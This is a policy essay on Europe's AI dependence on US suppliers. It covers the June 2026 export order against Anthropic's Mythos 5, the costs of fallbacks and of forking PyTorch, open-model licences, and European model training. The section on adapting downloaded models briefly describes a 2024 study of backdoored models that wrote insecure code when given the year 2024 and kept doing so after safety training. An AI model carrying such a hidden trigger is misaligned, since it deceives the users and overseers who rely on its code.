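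ENISA did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 until September. On 10 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that the agency was testing the model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). OpenAI was much quicker, and ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It is hard to say how much the export order delayed access to Mythos, because the talks on secure access were already slow before it.

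### A kill switch or the wrong instrument?

Many European politicians saw the order as proof that Washington has a kill switch, the power to turn off technology that other countries rely on. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the US had one and was more than willing to use it. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and the internet, and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Latombe thought the order refuted everyone who had said no US government would ever disrupt digital services against Europe.

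Christakis disagrees, based on what the government was trying to do. According to press reports, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for all users, including Americans. When the company refused, they had no obvious legal way to force it. US emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and no US agency can recall an AI model as it might recall a medicine. Export control was the strongest tool immediately available, and it applies to foreigners. On this view, the choice of export control explains the wording about nationality, and the government was content for the models to become unavailable in the United States as well as abroad.

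In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the Washington think tank CEPA, Reiners (2026) also calls the fears overblown. He sees a knee-jerk response to a suspected jailbreak, and adds that the White House could coerce its allies without ordering the country's most profitable companies to shut off their services.

This is a convincing account of the shutdown, but a less convincing one of how it ended. From 26 June, selected US organisations could use Mythos 5 again while foreign partners could not, so nationality mattered by then, whatever the officials had intended on 12 June. Even after the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for international partners. Christakis himself criticises the secrecy, the reported ninety-minute ultimatum and the lack of notice to allies, and he accepts that one government's decision took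 away a capability used worldwide.

The motive for a cut-off matters a great deal when deciding what to prepare for, even if it makes little difference to a customer who has just lost service. A dispute over one company's safeguards is likely to be short, and another US supplier can fill the gap. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) judged the short-term damage to Europe modest because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and open models could do most of the same work, apart from some cyberdefence. A deliberate attempt to coerce Europe would probably involve several US suppliers at once and last until one side gave in. The events of June 2026 are good evidence that the first kind of cut-off happens. They also show that a coercive cut-off is possible, but give little indication of how likely it is.

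Even in the first case, a second US supplier is not fully independent of the original one. In late June, after a request from the US administration, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved.

### Bargaining over prices, trade and rules

A supplier can profit from lock-in without any government involvement. If switching to a competitor would cost a ministry €1 million, its current supplier can raise the bill by almost that much in total before switching becomes cheaper. Asterès found steep price increases at contract renewal that fit this pattern, though rising costs may explain part of them. Competition law is the usual remedy. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has asked for comments on whether to give Microsoft's business software a special status that would let the CMA impose rules of conduct, partly so that customers can buy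 "at competitive prices". According to the CMA's *Invitation to comment*, considering this step does not assume any wrongdoing.

Governments can use access to technology as leverage in other disputes. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on US chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. A country that can buy its chips elsewhere has much less to fear from the export restrictions. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who heads the EuroStack Industry Initiative, says that the Commission weakened its plans for buying European technology under pressure from Washington. Her group campaigns for such rules, so she is well informed but not neutral, and nobody has published evidence that a specific threat changed the text.

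The US State Department's reply to the kill-switch charge was also about market access. On 16 July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent diplomats talking points, which Reuters obtained and The Jerusalem Post reported in *Rubio tells diplomats to push back on tech 'kill switch' talk*. In them, he denied that the government had any "magic button" and argued that pausing narrow uses of a technology, or testing it for 30 days before release, was not a kill switch. He did not mention the June order, which had gone well beyond a narrow pause. Rubio also told diplomats to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, including local content moderation rules, and to describe building rival AI systems from scratch as a waste of resources. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called such efforts "backward and counterproductive". As Reiners points out, Helberg did not address why Europeans want them.

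The EU asked the US to promise continued access, which would have been the simplest way to calm those fears. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. France had held up the decision until it received informal assurances that membership would not oblige the EU to copy US export controls on chip technology, such as those on ASML's machines. When Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, his first request was for guaranteed access to advanced US chips and AI models. He received no guarantee, formal or informal.

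This leverage has limits, because using it encourages customers to leave. The Trump administration relaxed controls on Nvidia's chip sales to China in 2025, arguing that the controls would only hand the market to the Chinese company Huawei. Reiners expects a similar effect in Europe, where cheap Chinese open-weight models are an obvious alternative. The EU also has some leverage. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand access to the most advanced models. The Commission has not said whether the approaching date helped ENISA get Mythos. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe could gain more influence by hosting data centres for US developers, which are short of computing power. Anthropic, for example, agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity owned by its competitor xAI.

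### When a fallback is worth paying for

A public body cannot change US law, but it can pay for a fallback, a second system that takes over if the first one stops. This is worth the money, on average, if

C < p × L

where C is the yearly cost of the fallback, p is the yearly chance of a cut-off, and L is the loss that the fallback would avert if the cut-off came.

Suppose a city's benefits office uses a US AI service to sort applications and draft replies. As a fallback, the office keeps an open-weight model on a rented European server, which staff test twice a year. The fallback costs €60,000 a year. If the US service were cut off for a month, the fallback would save the city €1.5 million in overtime, temporary staff and compensation for late payments (both figures are invented).

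| Yearly chance of a month-long cut-off | Average loss averted per year | Is a €60,000 fallback worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €15,000 | No |
| 4% | €60,000 | Break-even |
| 10% | €150,000 | Yes |

The answer changes when the annual chance of a cut-off reaches 4%, or one every 25 years. Nobody can say whether the true figure is higher or lower. The United States has used export controls in this way once, for less than three weeks, and most of the alternatives stayed online. One official could reasonably put the chance at 1% and another at 10%, and they would reach opposite conclusions from the same formula.

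The size of the loss matters as much. If only one supplier goes down, as in June 2026, the office might switch to another US service within days. The European fallback would then avert a loss of perhaps €100,000, so it would pay for itself only if the yearly chance of such a cut-off were above 60%. A standby contract with a second US supplier at €5,000 a year would be far better value, since it would break even at 5%. The case for the more expensive European fallback therefore depends almost entirely on the rarer event that all US suppliers become unavailable at once.

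Cities have reasons to spend more than the formula allows. It treats a 1% chance of losing €1.5 million as equivalent to a certain loss of €15,000, but the two are not equivalent for people who cannot pay their rent because a benefit is late. If every city lost its AI service in the same week, temporary staff would be scarce and expensive, which would increase the loss. Cities can reduce the cost of a fallback by sharing one. A credible fallback also helps in price negotiations. If it took €20,000 a year off the main contract, its net cost would fall to €40,000 and the break-even point would fall from 4% to about 2.7%.

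An idle fallback does not, however, protect data from compelled access. The applications still pass through the US supplier's machines every working day, and the city can prevent that only by moving the daily work off those machines. The EU's proposed procurement rules therefore have to cover who runs a service in normal times as well as who could take over in an emergency.

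## Building on open software released by platform companies

The benefits office's fallback, an open-weight model on a rented European server, would still run on software that US companies wrote. Almost every server that runs a model uses a library such as PyTorch. Large sites often manage their machines with Kubernetes, a program from Google that starts, moves and restarts software across many computers. Both are free and open source. If Europeans can safely build on them, they can save their money for things that aren't free, such as chips and data centres.

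The case for doing so runs as follows:

- A company cannot withdraw the licence for code it has already released.
- If the company later mismanages the project, anyone can fork it, which means continuing it independently from a copy of the code.
- A tool shared with the rest of the world costs less than one built at home, and far more people know how to use it.
- Depending on the company that released the code is therefore harmless.

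Platform companies cannot easily revoke the licences on open software they have already released. Apache 2.0, the licence for Kubernetes and for Google's TensorFlow and JAX libraries, describes its copyright grant as perpetual and irrevocable. PyTorch's BSD licence lacks those words, but lawyers generally treat it the same way for published copies. US export rules also largely exempt software that anyone can already download. Even Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese chip designers on Washington's export blacklist, build on PyTorch and have joined the foundation that hosts it. Huawei joined in October 2023 (Yue and Nagle, *Igniting Innovation*, 2025) and Cambricon in September 2026 (Linux Foundation, *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai*, 2026).

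The savings are real but hard to measure. In *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source to the Test*, Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu (2026) cite a 2021 study that found a return of four to five euros for every euro of public investment in open source. All three work for OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for open source and co-wrote that study, and the figure covers all kinds of open source. The benefit in skills is easier to see. Yue and Nagle report that almost 70% of machine-learning papers with published code use PyTorch, so a hospital that chose a home-grown library would have to retrain most of the specialists it hired.

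The premise about forks is weaker, because a licence determines what people may do with existing code but does not ensure that anyone will write the next version.

### Why companies give software away

Platform companies release open software partly to recruit engineers. People who learned a company's tools at university can start work there without retraining. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists recruitment among Google's reported reasons for releasing TensorFlow in 2015. A popular library also sets a standard. When outside researchers publish a new method in PyTorch, Meta can use it in its own products with little extra work, and Mark Zuckerberg has spoken publicly about how much Meta has gained this way.

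Free software can also raise demand for whatever the company sells. Google contributes to PyTorch, a rival's library, almost entirely to make it run on Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). One engineer told Osborne and colleagues that Amazon contributes to PyTorch because it wants to rent out servers, and Nvidia because it wants to sell chips. When Google released Kubernetes in 2014, Amazon was far ahead in the cloud market. Kubernetes gave companies a common way to run software on different clouds, which made it easier for Amazon's customers to leave.

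These motives make Google and Meta unlikely to start charging for a library, because they earn their money from other things. But the same motives give each company a reason to make the library work best with its own products.

### Four kinds of control

A company can control an open project through its licence, its name, the people who accept changes, and the hardware on which the code runs well. It can give up one of these and keep the rest.

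The licence protects copies already released, but the next version may have different terms. Before Meta handed over PyTorch, it required outside contributors to sign an agreement about the rights to their code, and Google did the same for TensorFlow. Such agreements often let the company release everyone's contributions on new terms. A permissive licence like BSD lets a company put the code into a closed product even without such an agreement.

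A European team could copy every line of TensorFlow but could not call the result TensorFlow, because Google owns the trademark. This matters because users look for the name. In 2020, Google put the trademark of Istio, a companion to Kubernetes, into a new organisation that Google had launched. IBM, which had helped to build Istio, complained publicly. In 2022, Google handed Istio to the foundation that hosts Kubernetes.

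The maintainers, who have the right to accept changes, largely determine the roadmap. Osborne and colleagues studied three AI projects from the period when a single company ran each one: PyTorch, TensorFlow, and Transformers, a library from the US company Hugging Face for downloading and adapting models. They identified who employed the author of every commit (a recorded set of changes to the code) up to September 2022. Meta's staff made 84% of the commits to PyTorch, Google's made 85% of those to TensorFlow, and Hugging Face's made 91% of those to Transformers.

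Osborne and colleagues also invited 350 outside contributors to be interviewed, and ten agreed. One described regular private meetings in which PyTorch's maintainers and selected companies exchanged their release plans. Ten volunteers are not enough to establish how common such meetings were, but anyone who read only the public discussion missed part of the decision-making.

The fourth kind of control, through hardware, is the hardest to escape by forking. Most of a model's running time is spent multiplying large tables of numbers. When a European developer uses PyTorch to do this on an Nvidia chip, PyTorch passes the job to cuBLAS, a library of optimized mathematical routines in Nvidia's CUDA toolkit. cuBLAS picks a routine suited to that chip and sends it to the hardware through Nvidia's driver. The developer can read and change PyTorch's code, but not the source code of cuBLAS, which Nvidia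 does not publish.

CUDA is free to download, but nobody outside Nvidia can fork it. Its licence forbids users to reverse engineer the output of its tools to run it on other companies' chips. Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006, so competitors have to catch up with two decades of tuning and of specialised code written for it by others.

PyTorch is one of the best ways to avoid depending on Nvidia's CUDA. AMD has a largely open-source toolkit, ROCm, and many PyTorch programs run on it without changes. PyTorch uses the device name "cuda" for AMD chips too, so existing programs keep working. Code written directly for CUDA still needs converting and tuning. According to the PyTorch Foundation (2026), one of its working groups now helps makers of other chips connect them to PyTorch. A European chip designer would therefore gain far more from good support in PyTorch than from a new European library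 without users.

Kubernetes has no closed layer of this kind. It runs on ordinary servers, and OVHcloud and all three hyperscalers sell it as a service. A customer can move a program between these providers fairly easily, unless the program relies on one provider's own databases or login system.

### PyTorch after Meta gave up sole control

In September 2022, Meta moved PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a US non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. Meta promised in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) to keep investing in PyTorch and using it as its main framework. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the new foundation's board handles money and broad strategy, while the technical maintainers kept their roles.

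Yue and Nagle used the move to test whether outsiders contribute more once no single company is in charge. PyTorch's licence stayed the same, so they could separate the effect of control from the effect of free access. They followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023 and identified employers from email addresses and online profiles. For each group, they estimated the chance that a contributor made at least one commit in a given month.

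| Contributors' employer | Active in a given month before the move | Active in a given month after it |
|---|---|---|
| All companies except Meta | 11% | 15% |
| Chip makers | 10% | 20% |
| Cloud and application companies | 12% | 11% |
| Meta | 12% | 12% |

Based on Yue and Nagle's regression results, outside companies' activity rose by about 35% from its level before the move, and chip makers' activity doubled. Yue and Nagle report smaller increases, of about 25% and 47%, mainly because they divide by the level after the move. Only the chip makers' increase was statistically significant.

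Yue and Nagle explain this by arguing that chip makers had the most to fear from Meta. Intel, for example, might spend years making its chips work with PyTorch, only for Meta to drop support for them. Companies that only built applications with PyTorch relied on a public interface that Meta was unlikely to change much. Unlike other chip makers, Nvidia contributed slightly less after the move, probably because dropping support for its chips was not a realistic option for any library.

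ChatGPT came out two months after the announcement, so a general rush into AI might have caused the increase. To check this, Yue and Nagle looked at TensorFlow, which stayed under Google's control, and found no such increase among chip makers there. Still, the study covers one event in one project, and that event affected every group of PyTorch contributors. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, though he and Yue state that it had no role in the analysis.

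PyTorch gained little extra work overall from Meta's handover. Activity among Meta's staff rose to about 16% during the handover and then fell, and the fall offset much of the gain elsewhere. Meta also kept a good deal of control. According to Yue and Nagle, as late as July 2024 only Meta employees could complete the final step of adding a change to the code, because Meta ran its own products on the newest version.

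European companies contributed little to PyTorch. None of the 25 companies with the most contributors was run from the EU. Two British chip designers, Graphcore and Arm, made 24 and 14 commits in three and a half years, while Nvidia made 4,028 and Meta 52,851. Hugging Face, which has French founders and a large office in Paris, made 12. Chip makers did not need a board seat to become more active, so European companies could have contributed more without one. Two European cloud companies, Nebius in Amsterdam and Nscale in London, bought top-tier memberships in October 2026, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *Announcements*.

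### When a sponsor's tool falls out of favour

Users of open software can lose out even when nobody withdraws it, as happened with TensorFlow. Google released TensorFlow more than a year before Meta released PyTorch, and for a while it was the obvious choice for anyone building a product. But researchers found PyTorch easier to use, new methods appeared in PyTorch first, and application developers followed. Google's researchers increasingly moved to JAX, a project Google still runs.

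Outside companies then contributed less to TensorFlow. Yue and Nagle's estimates imply that contributors from cloud and application companies were active in 9.5% of months before April 2022 and in 4.2% from October 2022 onwards. Google still maintains TensorFlow, and its licence is as permissive as before. But version 2.10, released in 2022, was the last that could use Nvidia chips directly under Windows, and Hugging Face dropped TensorFlow from version 5 of Transformers. A public body that built a system on TensorFlow in 2018 could legally run it forever, but it would find fewer new models, fewer add-ons and fewer job applicants who knew TensorFlow, and would eventually have to pay for a rewrite.

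Keeping the data and the trained model in formats that other libraries can read was better protection than a fork, because it makes a rewrite less work. A fork would not have helped, since the users had already left.

### Licence changes and the forks that followed

Sponsors have also changed the terms, though the best-known cases are tools for running software in general rather than AI libraries.

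| Software | What it does | Licence change | Fork and main backers | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Searches large collections of text | Elastic, 2021 | OpenSearch: Amazon | Elastic added an open-source licence again in 2024 |
| Terraform | Sets up cloud services from written instructions | HashiCorp, 2023 | OpenTofu: several smaller software firms | HashiCorp kept the new licence, and IBM bought the company in 2025 |
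| Redis | Keeps frequently used data in fast memory | Redis, 2024 | Valkey: Amazon, Google, Oracle and Ericsson, among others | Redis added an open-source licence again in 2025 |

Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp all wanted to stop competitors from selling their software as a service without sharing the revenue. Elastic and Redis offered a licence that required anyone selling the software as a service to publish the code of the entire service around it. HashiCorp banned competing commercial use of each version for four years, after which that version becomes open source. The Open Source Initiative does not recognise any of these terms as open source.

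Because of the forks, users who wanted an open-source version always had one. Valkey's backers announced it eight days after Redis changed its licence, and two of the three companies later reversed their licence changes at least in part. But each fork needed companies with revenue at stake. For OpenSearch and Valkey, these were mainly the hyperscalers, so European users relied on Amazon and Google to escape a smaller company's licence change. OpenTofu is more encouraging, because its smaller backers pledged 18 full-time engineers for five years. Forks also diverge from the original as both sides add features, which makes it harder for users to switch back.

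Meta and Google have less reason than Redis to attempt such a change, because their income does not depend on their libraries. Osborne and colleagues class open-source software as critical to Hugging Face's business but not to Meta's or Google's. If so, Transformers is more likely than PyTorch to get new licence terms, even though Hugging Face, which runs it, is a much smaller company. Since 2022, Meta has also been unable to release a closed version under PyTorch's name.

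### Llama and the limits of released models

Meta has kept far more control over its Llama models than over PyTorch. The Llama licence lets most people use, adapt and redistribute a model free of charge, but it bans certain uses and ends if the user breaks the terms. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Anyone who distributes an adapted version must put "Llama" at the start of its name.

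Meta's terms for Europeans became stricter with Llama 4, from April 2025. The exclusion it had introduced for image-reading models in Llama 3.2 covers every Llama 4 model it released, because they can all read images. People and companies based in the EU may still use products that contain the models. A German software company therefore could not run Llama 4 on its own server but could use a US company's service built on it, which would make it more dependent on US companies than running the model itself.

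Developers choose whether to impose such limits, and some use permissive licences that do not exclude Europeans. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses the equally permissive MIT licence for its R1 model.

Meta has since become more cautious about releasing models openly. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

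When a company stops releasing open models, the people who build on them lose more than a library's users do when its licence changes. Programmers can keep developing a library from its last open version, as Valkey's did, but a new generation of Llama would require another training run. Europeans can adapt the last version and hope that another company keeps releasing models, or they can pay for their own training.

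### Does openness entrench large companies?

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, argue that open releases can strengthen the companies behind them. Building AI on a large scale takes chips, data, skilled labour and access to customers, none of which a free library or model provides. But releasing one encourages outsiders to work in the company's preferred way, so the company can absorb their improvements cheaply. Talk of openness also helps companies argue for lighter regulation. Widder and colleagues accept that open systems make AI easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but they don't expect openness alone to spread power more widely.

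Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, they argue that open-weight models let more people decide how a model should behave, support independent research and can reduce market concentration. The disagreement is partly about what to compare openness with. A university with an open model is plainly better off than one that can only rent a closed model, but it is still far from being able to compete with Google.

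The history of these libraries supports a moderate version of the entrenchment argument. Google's early lead with TensorFlow did not last, so releasing the standard tool does not give a company a permanent hold on developers. But the developers who left TensorFlow moved to another US company's library, and most kept using Nvidia's chips. Open software also made it easier for customers to leave the hyperscalers, but it did not give them enough reason to. Kubernetes helped European cloud providers offer the same interface as Amazon, yet their market share nearly halved while Kubernetes was becoming the standard.

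### The price of a fork and the price of a say

The European Commission wants to fund the maintenance of essential open-source components and create a European capacity to fork them. It notes that US and Chinese technology companies provide a "massive share" of the money and work behind the foundations that maintain most such components. Europe could fork a project as large as PyTorch or employ enough people inside the original project to influence it.

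A full fork of PyTorch would have to keep up with the original. The PyTorch Foundation counted 4,415 commits in the second quarter of 2026, a pace of roughly 17,700 a year. Twenty-two contributors from Quansight, a US software consultancy, made 3,703 commits in three and a half years, or about 48 each per year. If a full-time engineer made 100 commits and cost €200,000 a year, including overheads (both figures are assumptions), the fork would need 177 engineers and cost about €35 million a year.

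It would also have to test every change on many kinds of chips. PyTorch's automated testing costs more than $1.5 million a month, according to the foundation, and Meta and Amazon pay the largest shares. That comes to about €16 million a year at $1.15 to the euro.

To gain influence over PyTorch itself, Europe could employ 20 engineers to work on it full-time. If each made 100 commits a year, together they would make 2,000, about 11% of the total. Quansight's 22 contributors made it the third-largest corporate contributor, after Meta and Nvidia. A top-tier membership of the PyTorch Foundation costs $350,000 a year (about €0.3 million) and includes a vote on its board and another on its technical council.

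| Option | Engineers | Other costs | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy and only repair security faults | 10 (€2 million) | €0.8 million for limited testing | €2.8 million |
| Employ maintainers in the original project | 20 (€4 million) | €0.3 million for membership | €4.3 million |
| Run a full fork | 177 (€35 million) | €16 million for testing | €51 million |

A full fork of PyTorch costs about twelve times as much as a say in the original. Even if every engineer managed 200 commits a year, the fork would cost about €33 million, and its testing alone costs more than three times as much as a say in the original. AI coding agents may reduce the number of engineers a fork needs, but they also help the original develop faster. Gates and colleagues price the Commission's planned maintenance fund at €350 million, which they call conservative. Spread over the seven years of the Commission's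 strategy, that is €50 million a year, so a full fork of PyTorch would use up the whole fund. Forking a smaller tool would cost much less. At €200,000 each, the 18 engineers pledged to OpenTofu would cost €3.6 million a year.

Twenty engineers can give Europeans a say in the project, but not control of it. They can repair faults that matter to Europeans, review other people's changes and argue for better support for non-Nvidia chips, but Meta could still outvote or outwork them. The project's host is also subject to US law. In October 2024, the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, removed about a dozen Russian developers from their ranks to comply with sanctions. The Russians lost their say in the project, although they kept all their rights under the licence.

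Nothing suggests that Europeans face similar sanctions, but employing maintainers also prepares for that possibility. Twenty experienced engineers who already know the code could start a fork within days, while newly hired staff would need months to learn it. If the original became closed to everyone outside the United States, companies in Japan, South Korea and China would also need a replacement and would probably help. Six equal partners could each pay €8.5 million of the €51 million.

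The developers of such a fork would also need a site to host the code and work on it. Most open-source developers, including PyTorch's, use GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In 2019 GitHub restricted the accounts of developers in Iran because of US sanctions, although their code was open source. The Commission plans to keep European copies of the most critical code and software packages, along with the machines to build programs from that code. This would cost little compared with a fork, and it is worth doing before the copies are needed.

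## Whether Europe should train its own models

A few dozen engineers could keep a library like PyTorch running without its sponsor, but each new generation of models takes another training run before anyone can fork it. European governments spent much of 2026 arguing over whether to pay for training runs of their own.

### Three options and their defenders

The most ambitious option is to train frontier models, those about as capable as the best in the world, in Europe. France and the Netherlands want to "double down" on developing such models and securing access to them, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Europe will bridge the tech gap* (2026). The two governments argue that technological leadership brings economic power, political influence and military capability.

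The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, asked more than 100 experts how Europe could train its own models. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises their answers. Because private money drives frontier development, the experts wanted the EU first to remove the obstacles that deter investors, starting with the shortage of computing power and energy. They also asked for clearer copyright and data protection rules on training data. Some also wanted public investment in alternatives to today's methods, where Europe might take the lead.

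A cheaper option is to train smaller open models for European languages and industries. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, recommended on 30 November that Europe develop its own language and industry models for research and cybersecurity, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). Most large models are trained mainly on English text, which leaves room for models trained on more Latvian text or more turbine maintenance records.

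The cheapest option is to adapt open-weight models made elsewhere. Epotentia's *The gaps in Europe’s Frontier AI Strategy* compares this to using established statistical methods. Researchers aren't expected to reinvent regression, yet funders often dismiss AI research as unoriginal if the researchers didn't train a new model, even when adapting an existing one was the hard part. Jo Caudron, a Belgian writer on technology and geopolitics, argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Europe needs the most useful models, not necessarily the most powerful.

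### What Europeans have trained so far

The table shows four European models and one project, with the figures their developers have published. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| Model or project | Parameters | Training text | Computer | Money | Licence and openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 (France, December 2025) | 675 billion, of which 41 billion work on each token | Not published | 3,000 Nvidia chips | Private; Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from ASML | Apache 2.0; weights, but no training data |
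| Apertus (Switzerland, September 2025) | 8 billion and 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages | Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer; up to 4,096 Nvidia chips | Swiss public funds | Apache 2.0; weights, code and the means to rebuild the training data |
| EuroLLM-22B (universities and companies in several countries) | 22 billion | About 4 trillion tokens in 35 languages | MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona; 400 Nvidia chips | EU research grants and computing time | Apache 2.0; weights, code and part of the data |
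| ALIA-40B (Spain, 2025) | 40 billion | 9.4 trillion tokens in 35 European languages, plus computer code | MareNostrum 5 | Spanish government | Apache 2.0; weights, code and a list of data sources |
| OpenEuroLLM (20 European organisations, from February 2025) | A family of models | Aims to cover the EU's official languages and several others | European public supercomputers | €37.4 million over three years, including €20.6 million from the EU | Promises open weights, code and data |

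Apertus is the most open of the finished models. Outside researchers can check what it was trained on, which is impossible with Mistral's models. Mistral has also kept some models proprietary, including Mistral Medium 3. Apertus's developers excluded text from websites whose owners had told AI companies not to collect it, even if the owners objected only after it was collected.

The public projects are small and overlap. OpenEuroLLM's budget is about €12.5 million a year, or roughly €620,000 for each organisation. Mistral raised 45 times the project's total budget in a single funding round. EuroLLM, ALIA and OpenEuroLLM train on largely the same European languages, and the first two used the same supercomputer. Several teams can try different methods, but each has to solve many of the same engineering problems.

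All of these models trail the US frontier, but the published comparisons are too old to show by how much in December 2026. The Apertus team compared its model mainly with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which date from 2024, and Mistral used Chinese models from 2025 for its comparison. Snabe's blueprint describes Europe as "far behind" the US and China in developing AI. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen conceded only that Europe was "maybe" behind on the most advanced models.

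A shortage of chips is only part of the explanation. Training takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters that work on each token and D is the number of tokens. For the larger Apertus model, that gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. ALIA took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ and EuroLLM about 0.5 × 10²⁴.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about half as many operations to train as Apertus but was much stronger on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, and that DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 22 per parameter. With these figures, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

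Some of that difference comes from the Swiss team's goals. It excluded text that others use and devoted part of its training to languages with few speakers. But DeepSeek also got more out of each operation. Its model sends each token only to the parts best suited to it, so it can store a great deal without using all of it for every token. DeepSeek published its methods, and Mistral Large 3 has a similar design. European public projects could therefore improve considerably without more chips if they hired and kept people who know how to use these methods.

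Grogan also cites a training cost of under $6 million for DeepSeek's later R1 model and says it refutes the idea that frontier models must cost billions. But the figure comes from the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 builds. DeepSeek counted 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour. It left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, so a team starting from scratch should expect to spend far more.

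### Adapting a downloaded model

Suppose a town hall wants an open-weight model to summarise residents' letters in the format its staff use. It first checks the licence and collects perhaps 2,000 old letters with good summaries. It then fine-tunes the model, which means briefly training it further on these examples to adjust its parameters so that it writes more like the town hall.

Changing every parameter of a large model takes many chips. A common shortcut called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction:

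W′ = W + BA

Here W is one of the model's many tables of numbers, and B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. For a model of moderate size, a few chips can do the work within hours or days.

Fine-tuning works well for adding format, tone and specialist vocabulary, but poorly for adding a language the model can barely use. That takes continued pre-training, in which the developer trains the model on billions of tokens of ordinary text. The Polish volunteers behind Bielik built a national model without training one from scratch, by continuing to train a small open Mistral model on Polish text.

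Staff then test the adapted model on letters it has not seen, and compare it with the original. If 180 of 200 summaries are acceptable, the score is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 86% to 94%, so a test of that size cannot show that one model is two points better than another. The town hall should also retest behaviour it did not try to change, because researchers have found that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests.

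Finally, someone has to host the model. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, or 35 GB if the host compresses each parameter to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 671 GB at one byte per parameter, which is more than eight 80 GB chips can hold, because all its parameters must be in memory even though it uses only a small share of them for each token. Most town halls would choose a smaller model or share a server, and the cost per letter would depend on how busy that server was.

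With an adapted model, the town hall controls where the letters go, what the machine records, and when the model changes. Grogan argues that this makes open weights the most governable kind of AI for a government, since no vendor can take them away.

Three things remain outside the town hall's control:

- It cannot inspect or correct the training data unless the developer published it. It might not know whether the model learned from pirated books, or had already seen the questions in a public test.
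- It can change some built-in behaviour but cannot be sure that it has found all of it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour from the larger models.
- It cannot make the developer release a better version, or decide what that version will be like. A LoRA correction also fits only the model it was trained on, so moving to another model means repeating the work. The letters, summaries and tests carry over, which makes them the most valuable thing for the town hall to own.

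### Chinese open-weight models

Many of the strongest models that Europeans can download are Chinese. Reiners says Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi perform about as well as their US counterparts and cost much less to run. Many have permissive licences that, unlike Meta's Llama 4 licence, don't exclude EU companies. A European company can run one of these models on its own server without sending anything to China.

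How close open models are to the frontier is disputed. Grogan writes that they have reached it, citing DeepSeek-R1, which matched or beat OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. But that result is almost two years old, and US companies have released several generations of models since. The AI Office's experts wrote more recently that non-frontier models are an "imperfect substitute" for frontier ones. Some of those experts work for European AI developers, which would benefit if the EU took that view.

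The export order of June 2026 offers some evidence for both sides. Other models, some of them open, could replace the withdrawn ones for most work, but the EU spent months trying to get Mythos for its cybersecurity agency. Chinese open models therefore seem good enough for much office work, while the remaining gap matters most for the tasks of greatest concern to governments, such as cybersecurity.

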